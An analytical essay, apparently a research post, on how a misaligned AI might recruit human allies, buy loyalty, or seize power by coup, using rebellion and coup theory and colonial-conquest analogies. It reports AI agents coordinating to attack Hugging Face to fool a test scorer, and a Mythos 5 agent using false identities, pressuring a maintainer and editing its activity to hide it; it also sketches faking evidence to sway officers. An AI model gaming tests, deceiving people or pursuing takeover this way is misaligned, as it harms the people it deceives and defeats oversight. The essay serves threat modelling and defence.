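An AI may not be able to tell whether any of these contracts exist, because its developer controls much of what it sees and could fake both the documents and the trusted people's messages. The proposal accepts this objection and suggests that promises would be more believable to an AI that could move around the internet freely, because a live video call is harder to fake than an email. But such an AI would be harder for humans to monitor, so giving it this freedom could also make it more dangerous.

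One participant in the discussion of the proposal says that people very often lie to models and threaten them. An AI with evidence of this might reasonably put less trust in a new promise, even one backed by a contract.

Timing is another difficulty. Some participants argue that humans shouldn't hand over large rewards until they can reliably stop dangerous AIs, since the money might help one of them take over. But by then humans would no longer need the AI's cooperation, so the AI has the same reason as Myerson's captains to doubt that it will be rewarded. Small early payments might help establish a record of keeping promises. For example, the proposal's author would be happy to give $100 to a malaria charity at an AI's request.

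Other critics object to making the promises at all. They fear that rewards would encourage blackmail, or that well-known researchers would come to feel indebted to a manipulative system. Individual researchers might also start negotiating on their own, which would give an insurgent AI the private access to separate humans that divide-and-rule requires. A single public policy on deals would reduce this danger and be easier for an AI to check than a private assurance.

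Defenders can clearly make more believable promises than an insurgent can, because their courts already enforce contracts between people and they can reward an AI without overthrowing the institutions that back the promise. It is less certain that they would use this advantage, because a company has to admit that its own AI may be misaligned before it can offer to reward good behaviour.

### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

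The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a historical test, because small groups of newcomers won with the help of local allies and then ruled them. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a moderately superior AI might do something similar. He warns that he isn't a historian, and his troop numbers are rough.

Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, who made up about 99 per cent of his army. Many of these warriors came from Tlaxcala, a rival of the Aztecs, and from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Other cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs or remained neutral, and some joined Cortés but later abandoned him.

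Kokotajlo reports that the Spanish later broke treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. But their treatment of the allies varied. Tlaxcalans later claimed that Cortés had promised them lasting freedom from tribute. The Tlaxcalans kept their own local government and won privileges that their neighbours lacked, but they still had to pay tribute. The leaders of Huejotzingo, another city that had helped the Spanish, wrote to the king in 1560 to protest that heavy tribute was ruining them.

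Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor by surprise, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. Some Inca generals helped him take Cuzco, the capital. The Spanish then ruled through Manco Inca, who gained the title of emperor but little power. Manco escaped and rebelled. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco.

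Manco's position resembles that of the weaker allies in the example where the 5 becomes an 8. By the time he tried to remove the Spanish, they no longer depended on him. In Mexico, allies who judged Cortés by his 1,000 men would have underestimated him because more Spaniards could cross the ocean. Smallpox was also killing the local population, so Spanish power would have grown relative to theirs even without reinforcements.

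Tlaxcala fits Myerson's theory less well. Its people couldn't depose the Spanish king, yet they received some lasting rewards, possibly because Spain still needed local allies for government and further conquests. If so, an AI that no longer needed human help after a takeover would lack this reason to keep rewarding its allies.

The alliances also show that people may join an insurgent even if its promises are weak. Like the outsiders in selectorate theory, cities that already paid tribute to the Aztecs had less to lose from a change of ruler. They also couldn't know how Spanish rule would turn out. The theory explains why they should have worried, but it doesn't show that joining was a mistake given what they knew.

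Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can conquer large areas with a modest lead in technology and strategy, even if it knows little about the place and its members fight each other. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a larger Spanish force sent to arrest him.

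Kokotajlo thinks weapons alone can't explain this, because he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders' experience of earlier conquests made them better at diplomacy, and that superior intelligence might give an AI a similar advantage. A takeover might then begin as a war between two groups of humans, one of which had AI advisers that gradually became its real rulers.

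Critics of the essay, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease deserved much more of the credit. Smallpox killed Aztec soldiers and commanders while Cortés prepared his final attack. Kokotajlo first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limitation after reading three history books. Afonso's victories did not depend on an epidemic, but he captured ports and never tried to rule the empires behind them, so they are weaker evidence about conquering a whole society.

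The historian Matthew Restall and the political scientist J. C. Sharman have challenged the traditional picture of a few Europeans rapidly conquering the world. Local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico, and for a long time European control was much patchier than the conquerors claimed. On this view, Cortés looks more like one participant in a large revolt against the Aztec empire than its conqueror. His success is therefore weaker evidence of what a small group can do alone, but a stronger reason to worry about divisions among the defenders.

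A supporter of the analogy can answer that slow or incomplete control matters little if the chance to resist has already passed. Manco rebelled only a few years after Pizarro arrived, and it was already too late to expel the Spanish. But the Spanish conquered the Aztecs and Incas quickly partly because both had emperors the Spanish could capture and subjects who wanted a change. The Maya were divided among many small states, with no central ruler to capture, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697.

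## Recruiting the first followers

An insurgent can bargain with captains, officials and rival factions because they already have something it needs. Its first followers, however, are usually ordinary people with little to offer except their time and their willingness to take risks. For most of them, staying at home looks like the sensible choice.

### Why anyone joins a rebellion

Suppose a farmer would gain 10,000 if the ruler fell, whether or not he joined the revolt. By joining, he raises its chance of success by 1 in 100,000, which is worth 0.1 to him. If the danger of joining amounts to a loss of 500, he does better to stay at home. If everyone reasons this way, nobody revolts. The economists Mancur Olson and Gordon Tullock described this free-rider problem in 1965 and 1971 respectively.

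But people do revolt. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) calls this a veridical paradox, a term from the philosopher Quine, because the reasoning is correct but its conclusion is absurd. Olson's own solution was the selective incentive, a private reward that only participants receive. Any reward above 499.9 would bring in the farmer. Ideology can also bring people in if they value taking part for its own sake. Social ties can do the same if a man would be ashamed to let his friends fight without him, and coercion can if rebels punish those who stay at home.

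Mark Lichbach, a political scientist, sorted some twenty proposed solutions into four types, which he called market, community, contract and hierarchy. Courtois and colleagues find none of the solutions in the literature entirely satisfactory. One difficulty is that somebody has to provide rewards or carry out punishments before the rebels have an organisation.

As in Dal Bó's model, someone whose help is unlikely to be decisive can ignore most of the harm a takeover would do to him. If a takeover would cost the farmer 10,000 and his help made it 1 in 100,000 more likely, a misaligned AI would have to pay him 500.1, while a popular rebel would have to pay him 499.9. The AI is still at a disadvantage because a popular rebel can replace much of this payment with conviction or friendship.

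Defenders have a free-rider problem too. If reporting a suspicious approach is tiresome or risky, each person who notices one may leave the reporting to someone else.

### Rebellion as a job

Grossman (1991), in *A General Equilibrium Model of Insurrections*, treats rebellion as a way to earn a living. A ruler sets a tax and a wage for soldiers, and peasant families divide their time between farming, soldiering and insurrection. If the insurrection succeeds, only those who took part share the spoils, so peasants have no incentive to free ride.

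To simplify, suppose a season's farming produces 10 and the ruler takes 4 in tax. If an insurrection has a 10 per cent chance of success, a rebel's share of the winnings must be at least 60 to match, on average, the farmer's income of 6. A soldier whom the ruler pays only if the insurrection fails needs a wage of about 6.7. The ruler can draw people away from the rebels by cutting taxes or by hiring them as soldiers.

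An AI would have to promise much more, because its recruits would also doubt that it would share the spoils after winning. If they thought they had a 10 per cent chance of being paid after a victory, the AI would have to promise 600 instead of 60. Defenders such as companies and governments could also compete for skilled people by giving them well-paid legal work. This would raise the price an AI had to pay for their time, just as the ruler's army does in Grossman's model.

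### Controlling followers at a distance

A recruit who accepts the money may still run away or avoid the fighting. In *Recruitment and Allegiance*, Gates (2002) models the rebel leader as an employer who can't fully observe his workers, and argues that geography, ethnicity and ideology affect whom he can recruit and whether they stay loyal.

These factors can substitute for one another. Suppose a fighter gains 5 by avoiding a dangerous task and loses 10 if he is caught. Near the leader's base, he has a 60 per cent chance of being caught, so the expected punishment is 6 and he does the task. Far away, the chance is 20 per cent and the expected punishment is only 2, so the leader has to make up the difference of 3. He could offer a reward for success, or rely on the fighter's loyalty to his ethnic group or belief in the cause.

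Mahmud and Vargas add that size makes control harder. In their model, bigger armies have more power but are less able to prevent desertion.

Distance would affect an AI differently. It could stay in touch with a follower anywhere, and it might easily check work he did on a computer. But without police or soldiers, it would have trouble punishing him. Even if it noticed 90 per cent of his failures, a punishment of only 1 would give an expected penalty of 0.9, and the AI would still need 4.1 from rewards or loyalty.

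An AI has no ethnic group, home town or childhood friends, so it can't count on the loyalty that comes with them. Ideology is a more promising way to recruit because an AI can argue for any cause. It could support different causes in different conversations, but followers who discovered this would have good reason to doubt that it believed in any of them. Working through a human sponsor would give it access to the sponsor's social ties, but the followers would be loyal to the sponsor.

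Rebels also need the civilians around them to provide food and keep quiet. Keister and Slantchev (2014) model rebels who govern civilians through coercion, services and the ideological position they choose. An AI without territory can't tax or police a village, but it could provide services such as advice or skilled work. People would depend little on these services if they could get them from other AI systems.

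### What money attracts

Jeremy Weinstein, a political scientist, argued in a 2005 article on rebel recruitment and his 2007 book *Inside Rebellion* that paying recruits can solve the free-rider problem but still attract the wrong people. A leader wants committed followers but can't tell who is committed. If he pays, people who only want the money will claim to believe in the cause.

Suppose joining costs everyone 5. Committed people value the cause at 6, while opportunists value it at nothing. Without pay, only the committed join, so a leader too poor to pay doesn't need to screen out opportunists. If the leader pays 5.5, both types join, and if one potential recruit in ten is committed, nine tenths of his army will be opportunists.

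Weinstein's main example of a poor group is Uganda's National Resistance Army, which began in 1981 with a few dozen armed men. It depended on villagers for food and shelter, built a disciplined force and took power in 1986. In Mozambique, Renamo had support from Rhodesia and later South Africa. It relied heavily on looting and abduction, and its fighters committed widespread abuses against civilians. Within Peru's Shining Path, the branch in the coca-growing Upper Huallaga valley had drug money, and Weinstein found its members less disciplined than those in the poorer highlands.

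These are a few carefully chosen cases, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the pattern. The Shining Path also killed thousands of civilians despite being poor, although Weinstein argues that it chose its victims more selectively where it had little money.

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), which has fought Uganda's government since 1988, is a harder case for the theory. *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (Beber and Blattman 2013) describes how its leader, Joseph Kony, began with a few hundred poorly equipped fighters and little popular support. The group's poverty didn't bring him committed volunteers, so he abducted people. A poor group attracts believers only if it has a cause that enough people believe in.

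An AI with money would probably attract opportunists, who might also sell what they knew to the defenders. As with the bribed officials, this risk matters most when the help has to stay secret for months. An AI without money would need committed followers, perhaps people who think machines should govern or who hate the present order enough to accept almost any alternative. If it found too few, it would be short of volunteers, as Kony was, but would have no means of abducting people to make up the numbers.

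Humphreys and Weinstein (2008), in *Who Fights?*, tested several explanations for joining by surveying 1,043 former fighters from Sierra Leone's civil war and 184 people who had not fought. Poverty, little education and alienation from politics made people more likely to join the rebels. But they also predicted who joined the militias defending the government, so grievances against the state can't be the whole explanation. Offers of money, the hope of being safer inside a group and ties to existing members also mattered.

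Nearly nine in ten fighters from the main rebel group, the Revolutionary United Front, said it had abducted them. Some may have said so to avoid blame, and the survey could reach only survivors. Even so, theories of why volunteers join can explain only a small part of that group's recruitment.

### When staying neutral is dangerous

Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, dispute the free-rider problem's assumption that people are safe at home. They argue that in many civil wars, staying out was at least as dangerous as taking part. Rebels often had weapons, hiding places and warning of attacks, which their neighbours lacked. Their evidence includes records from the Phoenix Program, in which American and South Vietnamese forces tried to capture or kill the Vietcong's secret organisers.

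If neutral villagers have a 10 per cent chance of being killed each year and rebels have an 8 per cent chance, a villager who cares only about survival should join the rebels, even if he expects nothing from their victory. A government that creates these odds by punishing whole villages gives the rebels recruits they don't have to reward.

An AI couldn't benefit in the same way unless it could protect people, and it has nowhere to hide them. Defenders could still weaken the incentive to stay neutral by punishing people indiscriminately, for example by treating everyone who had worked with a particular AI system as a collaborator. Those people would have less to lose by helping the AI, although helping it wouldn't make them safer.

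### Followers taken by force

Gates (2017) reports in *Membership matters* that rebel groups that use forced recruitment keep their members at least as well as groups of volunteers, even though kidnapped recruits might be expected to leave at the first opportunity. Beber and Blattman try to explain how forced recruitment can work.

In the model, a leader can't observe a recruit's effort, but he can see whether a raid succeeded. An adult recruit chooses an effort between 0 and 1, which equals the chance of success and reduces his payoff by its square. His best choice is half the difference between what he receives after success and after failure. A leader can therefore get the same effort by raising what the recruit receives after success or by lowering what he receives after failure.

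| | Reward only | Smaller reward and a punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit's payoff after success | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Recruit's payoff after failure | 0 | −0.3 |
| Effort | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Overall value to the recruit | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Leader's expected cost if punishment costs as much as reward | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| Leader's expected cost if punishment costs a twentieth as much | 0.108 | 0.030 |

The threat burdens the leader much less when punishing recruits does him little harm, which is likely if he has no popular support to lose and his foreign sponsor doesn't care about human rights. A recruit will accept a payoff of −0.21 only if he thinks leaving would be even worse. The leader therefore gains by making escape harder, or by convincing recruits that they have nowhere to go.

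The LRA did both. It took abductees to bases in Sudan and beat or killed people who tried to escape. It forced 12 per cent of the abductees in the survey to kill a relative or close friend, which made them fear that their communities would never take them back. When the Ugandan government offered an amnesty, Kony banned his troops from owning radios. Abductees who heard about the offer anyway were told that it was a trick.

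Beber and Blattman surveyed 1,360 young people from northern Uganda, including 688 whom the LRA had abducted. Only 5 per cent of abductees had ever received a material reward, but 31 per cent said they had felt allegiance to the group at some point, rising to 63 per cent among those held for more than two months. Children aged 11 to 13 stayed for about a year on average, compared with four and a half months for people in their mid-twenties. Children were less effective fighters but easier to mislead and indoctrinate.

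The LRA abducted people almost at random, so self-selection is unlikely to explain these differences, although the survey misses those who died. Coercion also had limits, since about 82 per cent of all abductees eventually escaped and survived. Many described a moment of awakening, often when they realised that the promised victory and rewards would never come.

An AI without territory or armed men couldn't hold people like this. But a helper who had already broken the law for it might believe he had no way back, and keep helping out of fear of prison even if the AI never threatened him. Defenders could reduce this fear by offering leniency to helpers who came forward early, and by making sure they knew about the offer. Ugandan efforts to counter LRA propaganda had a similar purpose.

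### Copies instead of recruits

A misaligned AI might avoid most of these difficulties by using copies of itself. Copies don't need wages, and they might share its aims. The best evidence so far on how large numbers of AI agents behave together comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

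OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible, although the agents weren't told so. Agents looking for ways to cheat found that they could leave one another messages. About 1,200 eventually used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

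Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. A few acted as coordinators and gave out assignments. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in.

METR noticed no free-riding, although Tullock's argument implies that few agents would volunteer, because a way to fool the scorer would help every agent, even those that had done nothing to find it. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that could make them fail. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little working time left and persuade them to take these risks. One agent that had promised to take part tried to delay, and another pressed it to keep its word.

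Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their own chances of a passing score. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one reasoned before agreeing to end its run. Another agent behaved more like Olson's free rider. It had invented a way to gather information for the others but removed its own version shortly before finishing, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

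Copies may also be better than people at keeping secrets. If 700 human rebels each had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting the authorities, the chance that all would stay silent would be less than 1 in 1,000. In the July incident, METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did. Around 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal OpenAI model, so their decisions were far from independent. The rest were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that agents didn't have to be exact copies to cooperate.

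This similarity could also help defenders. If one copy would report a plot, many others may too, and defenders can study a single copy to learn how the rest are likely to behave. In this case, one agent refused to join the attack because it recognised it as malicious, while many others saw that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

The agents had the same origin, but some problems of control remained. Agents ignored requests to wait, overwrote one another's work and posted under the wrong name. After one of these mix-ups, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. Like the larger armies in the model by Mahmud and Vargas, the group gained power as it grew but became harder to coordinate.

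The agents also depended on computers that other people controlled. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why but suspects an external process. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Copies can't run without computing power, which makes it harder for them to scatter and hide as human rebels can.

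The agents in the incident were trying to pass their tests, not take over, and a trick that worked for one could have worked for all. Power is harder to share, so copies that each sought control for a separate purpose might turn on one another. Training may also explain some of the cooperation, because one researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. METR relied heavily on AI systems to analyse the records, and warns that these systems made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

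Copies of an AI can replace programmers, analysts and organisers more easily than they can replace people with legal authority or physical access. Even during this attack, some agents asked the owners of private datasets for permission to see them, and a few received it. An insurgent AI might therefore need only a few people, but they would be people its copies couldn't replace.

### Persuading people who don't know they are recruits

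An AI may be able to persuade such people without offering them anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text and then rated it again. The table shows how far each type of human persuader moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat.

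| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They could choose the topics, earn bonuses of up to £1,000, and practise during coaching against the AI that had beaten them. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

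The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured real donations and found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. This is stronger evidence than a change in stated opinion, but giving to a respected charity is legal, and the people in these experiments had no reason to expect that agreeing would put them in danger.

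An attempt to recruit someone can fail when the target has a reason to be careful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, saw this during a cybersecurity test, when an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the agent researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and pressured one maintainer to approve the code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

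Such behaviour was uncommon in the test but not unique. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber-misuse protections switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled.

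One refusal can't show how often people would resist. But the maintainer had two advantages over the people in the persuasion experiments. He could inspect the code himself instead of judging the agent's arguments, and rejecting doubtful contributions was part of his job. Institutions can give other people similar advantages by letting them check a request independently and refuse it without having to win an argument.

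### Keeping a follower at risk

Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in opinion immediately after conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A rebel's follower has to stay convinced for months while his family, the police and the news give him reasons to leave. If 10 per cent of followers leave each month, 28 per cent remain after a year. The leader also has to keep his followers obedient, which requires some combination of the rewards, loyalty and punishments in Gates's model.

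The escapes from the LRA suggest that persuasion can weaken when people compare promises with results. Friends and family can speed this up by offering a different account of what is happening. Unlike a human leader, an AI could talk privately to every follower for as long as each wanted. It could answer a doubt within seconds, before the follower discussed it with anyone else. But a change of opinion after one short conversation is weak evidence that such attention would keep someone loyal when he faced prison.

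An AI might not need lasting loyalty from most of its human helpers. If the maintainer had approved the malicious code, that one decision would have achieved the agent's goal, and he needn't have known he was helping an AI. But an insurgent does need followers for work that is long, secret and dangerous, and an AI has few of the things that have kept human rebels together through such work.

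## Seizing the state from inside by coup

A coup needs far fewer followers than a rebellion, and they usually have to take risks for days instead of years. The plotters are still insurgents, but they start much closer to power. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose list of coup attempts many researchers use, count only attempts by elites who already belong to the state apparatus, such as army officers.

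### What officers expect of one another

Plotters rarely command most of the army. They win when the rest of the army decides not to fight them, so the outcome depends on what officers expect their colleagues to do.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of why some coups succeed and others fail, treats coups as coordination games. Orbach (2017), in a review of the book titled *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains that officers join the side they think most others will join, even if they dislike it. Other writers had compared coups to battles, which the more skilful side wins, or to elections, which the more popular side wins. Singh interviewed officers who had fought on either side of coups in Ghana, and most told him that their political beliefs had little influence on which side they chose. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*,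 they were also unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause, which helps explain why coups usually cause few casualties.

Suppose a president has ten garrison commanders, and a coup succeeds if at least six of them support it. Each commander faces these payoffs:

| | The coup succeeds | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He supports it | 2 (promotion) | −8 (prison or death) |
| He stays loyal | −4 (dismissal) | 0 |

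A commander whose own unit is unlikely to decide the outcome does better by supporting the coup whenever he thinks its chance of success is above 57 per cent. The outcome can therefore depend entirely on what the commanders believe about the coup's chances. If all ten put the chance at 90 per cent, supporting it is worth 1 and staying loyal is worth −3.6, so they all support it and it succeeds. If they put it at 20 per cent, supporting it is worth −6 and staying loyal −0.8, so they all stay loyal and it fails.

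Because of the free-rider problem, the commanders' politics may not matter at all. Even a commander who would gain an extra 5 from the president's fall, whichever side he took, still waits until the coup has a 57 per cent chance of success before joining.

Plotters often seize radio and television stations because a broadcast can change everybody's beliefs at once. Singh argues that the most important message to broadcast is that the coup has already succeeded. A public broadcast works better than private telephone calls because each commander knows that the others have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces Singh's use of the idea to the work of Michael Chwe.

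The side with more force can lose such a contest. In August 1991, the Soviet Union's most senior military leaders supported a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin's camp had far fewer troops, but in Singh's account it spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and cancelled an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

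Officers can also learn from protests. In *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'État*, Casper and Tyson (2014) model elites who must decide whether to join a coup without knowing how vulnerable the ruler is. All the elites can see a protest, and it gives them some information about what ordinary citizens think of him. Suppose the ten commanders give a coup a 40 per cent chance, and then a huge crowd gathers. If such a crowd is three times as likely when a coup would succeed as when it would fail, they should raise their estimate to 67 per cent, which is enough for them to join.

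### Success rates and the plotters' position

About half of all coup attempts succeed. The October 2024 version of Powell and Thyne's list contains 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. Singh's list, which ends in 2000, has 238 successes in 471 attempts.

Singh divides plotters into three groups by rank. The top consists mostly of generals, the middle of majors and colonels, and the bottom of ordinary soldiers and officers up to captain. He finds that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often. This supports his theory, because generals have more influence over what other officers believe, even though majors and colonels directly command the fighting units.

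Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, classify plotters by their political position instead. Elite officers, such as chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, succeeded in 76 per cent of their attempts between 1950 and 2017, compared with 29 per cent for officers outside the political elite. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he led a coup in Egypt in 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954. Albrecht and colleagues count him as an outsider the first time and a member of the elite the second, because by then he sat on the junta.

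Generals may be better at judging when an attempt will work, so these figures don't show that promoting a plotter would raise his chances from 29 to 76 per cent. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) makes a related argument about the overall success rate. If a plotter values success at 10 and failure at −10, he will wait until his chance of success reaches 50 per cent. A stronger government would then face fewer attempts, but those attempts would succeed about as often, because the success rate would mostly measure how much risk plotters accept.

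An AI might accept very different risks. Suppose it values success at 10. If failure meant losing only one copy, which it values at 1, it would try with about a 9 per cent chance of success. If failure would expose every copy, a loss of 90, it would wait for a 90 per cent chance. The historical rate of one half is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI would try or succeed.

### Where the coordination theory falls short

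Plotters can't always change soldiers' beliefs with a broadcast, because those beliefs have other causes. On 20 July 1944, the German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was with them. But both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive, so the coup collapsed once it became clear that he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to crush it. Orbach concludes from these cases that ideology and civilian leaders matter more than Singh allows.

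Singh can reply that ideology mattered here because officers used it to predict what their colleagues would do. But an officer's own views also matter when his choice might decide the outcome. In the example, a commander whose unit was decisive would get a payoff of 2 from supporting the coup and 0 from stopping it. If the president's fall lowered his payoff by 5, he would stop the coup. Something similar may have happened in Ghana in 1967, when plotters controlled the flow of information and nearly won, but loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them. The Strategy Bridge cites this as a case of loyalty overcoming the plotters' messaging.

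The failed Turkish coup of 2016 raises another difficulty. Soldiers took over the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan escaped and spoke to the nation through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the soldiers' tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Singh had argued that street protests were unlikely to stop a coup that was otherwise succeeding. Orbach thinks that this claim needs re-examining and that no side in a modern country can expect to silence the other.

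### Coup-proofing as divide-and-rule

Rulers who fear their own officers try to stop them from coordinating. They move commanders between units, create rival forces and purge people they distrust. Political scientists call this defensive form of divide-and-rule coup-proofing.

Coup-proofing can work even if it changes only a few people. Suppose two of ten commanders start a coup. A third will join once he sees two units in revolt, a fourth once he sees three, and so on, until all ten have joined. If the president has already replaced the fourth commander with someone who will never join, the coup stops at three units, because the fifth commander is waiting to see four. A false broadcast that nine units had joined could still win over the others, so coup-proofing works better when rulers also control what officers hear.

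The president may not know whom to replace, and officers who expect a purge may act first. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators therefore tend to purge rivals when the rivals are temporarily less able to carry out a coup. If so, the absence of a coup after a purge is weak evidence that the purge prevented one, because the ruler chose a time when a coup was already less likely.

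Erica De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'État*, found that rival forces made coup attempts more likely to fail, but that creating a new force could provoke an attempt. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, found that plotters were more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, and less likely to capture him if he had a presidential guard.

In Capozza's model, fear of being purged with the losers may also make undecided officers rush to join the likely winner. A reputation for brutality can therefore help plotters, but if they are too brutal, nobody thinks their side is worth joining. Capozza also concludes that selective terror protects a regime while indiscriminate terror can bring it down. This fits models of entrenched rulers, in which selective punishment also has the advantage.

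Coup-proofing makes a military less effective. Officers who can't train together or talk freely will find it harder to overthrow the president, but also harder to fight an enemy. Defenders who used these methods against an AI would have the same problem, because their officers might need to act together to stop it.

### When the plotter is an AI

An AI outside the state would lack the position from which people normally launch coups. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* finds that the military's existing influence over government is the strongest predictor of a coup, more than six times as important as the next one. This relationship is not necessarily causal, but people who already have political influence and armed subordinates are plausibly the best placed to take full control of the government.

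An AI that openly led a coup would also have trouble attracting officers. In the example, they join partly because the winner promotes his supporters and dismisses everyone else. If they expect an AI to dismiss everyone after it wins, then even at a 90 per cent chance of success, supporting it is worth −4.4 and staying loyal is worth −3.6. They would stay loyal at any chance of success short of certainty, so the AI couldn't benefit from making its victory look inevitable.

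An AI might do better by influencing what officers believed about one another while hiding its own role. For instance, it might imitate a trusted general or make a protest look larger than it was. But people discount evidence that they know is easy to fake. If commanders thought they were only one and a half times as likely to see a huge crowd when a coup would succeed as when it would fail, seeing one would raise their estimate of the coup's chances from 40 to 50 per cent, and they would stay loyal.

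Fakes could harm the defenders too. Erdoğan's phone call helped him because people believed it was really him. If nobody trusted messages from either side, officers would rely on their prior beliefs, which would usually favour the government. Defenders would therefore benefit from being able to confirm orders through more than one channel.

A message also carries more weight when its sender has force behind it. In 2007, the Turkish army posted a statement on its website in what commentators called an "e-coup". The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* includes this among several examples of coups that may need no physical force. Anyone could have written the statement, but people had reason to take it seriously because the army had troops.

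All this changes if AI systems replace the troops. Copies of one model would not have to guess each other's actions the way ten human commanders would. Replacing one copy with another would not interrupt the coup either, because the new copy would probably make the same choice.

### Three ways AI could help a small group seize power

The possibility of replacing soldiers is central to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). The report focuses mainly on people who would use AI to seize power, such as the head of an AI company, a head of state or a military commander. It considers AI systems that surpass top human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons.

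The first of the three risk factors they identify is that AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, which limits what any leader can do. Suppose an army buys robots that it has trained to obey both the law and the president, without saying which comes first. The robots might obey the president even if he ordered a coup.

Their second risk factor is secret loyalty. A company executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including systems the company later sells to the army. By then, there might be no human developers for buyers to ask about it.

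The third is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Rising costs might leave only one or two leading developers, or a government might merge them. If AI systems could do AI research, the leader might pull further ahead. Executives could then restrict access to the best systems on security grounds but keep using them themselves.

These factors can reinforce one another. Davidson and colleagues imagine a director of a US government AI project who replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He has those systems build secret loyalties into the military's drones and tanks. When he sends robots to surround the White House, the generals can't override his orders.

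The first two factors reduce the number of people whose expectations matter. In the earlier example, a person who controls six of the ten units no longer has to persuade any commander that the others will join. This could make coups possible in countries where they now seem very unlikely. According to Timoneda et al., nearly three quarters of coup attempts occur in dictatorships. Davidson and colleagues think mature democracies avoid coups largely because their soldiers remain loyal to democratic institutions.

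The argument depends on several things that may not happen. When the report came out in April 2025, all three risk factors required AI far more capable than any that existed. The first two also require governments or armies to use such systems widely, and officials would probably test them carefully first. The report makes no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power.

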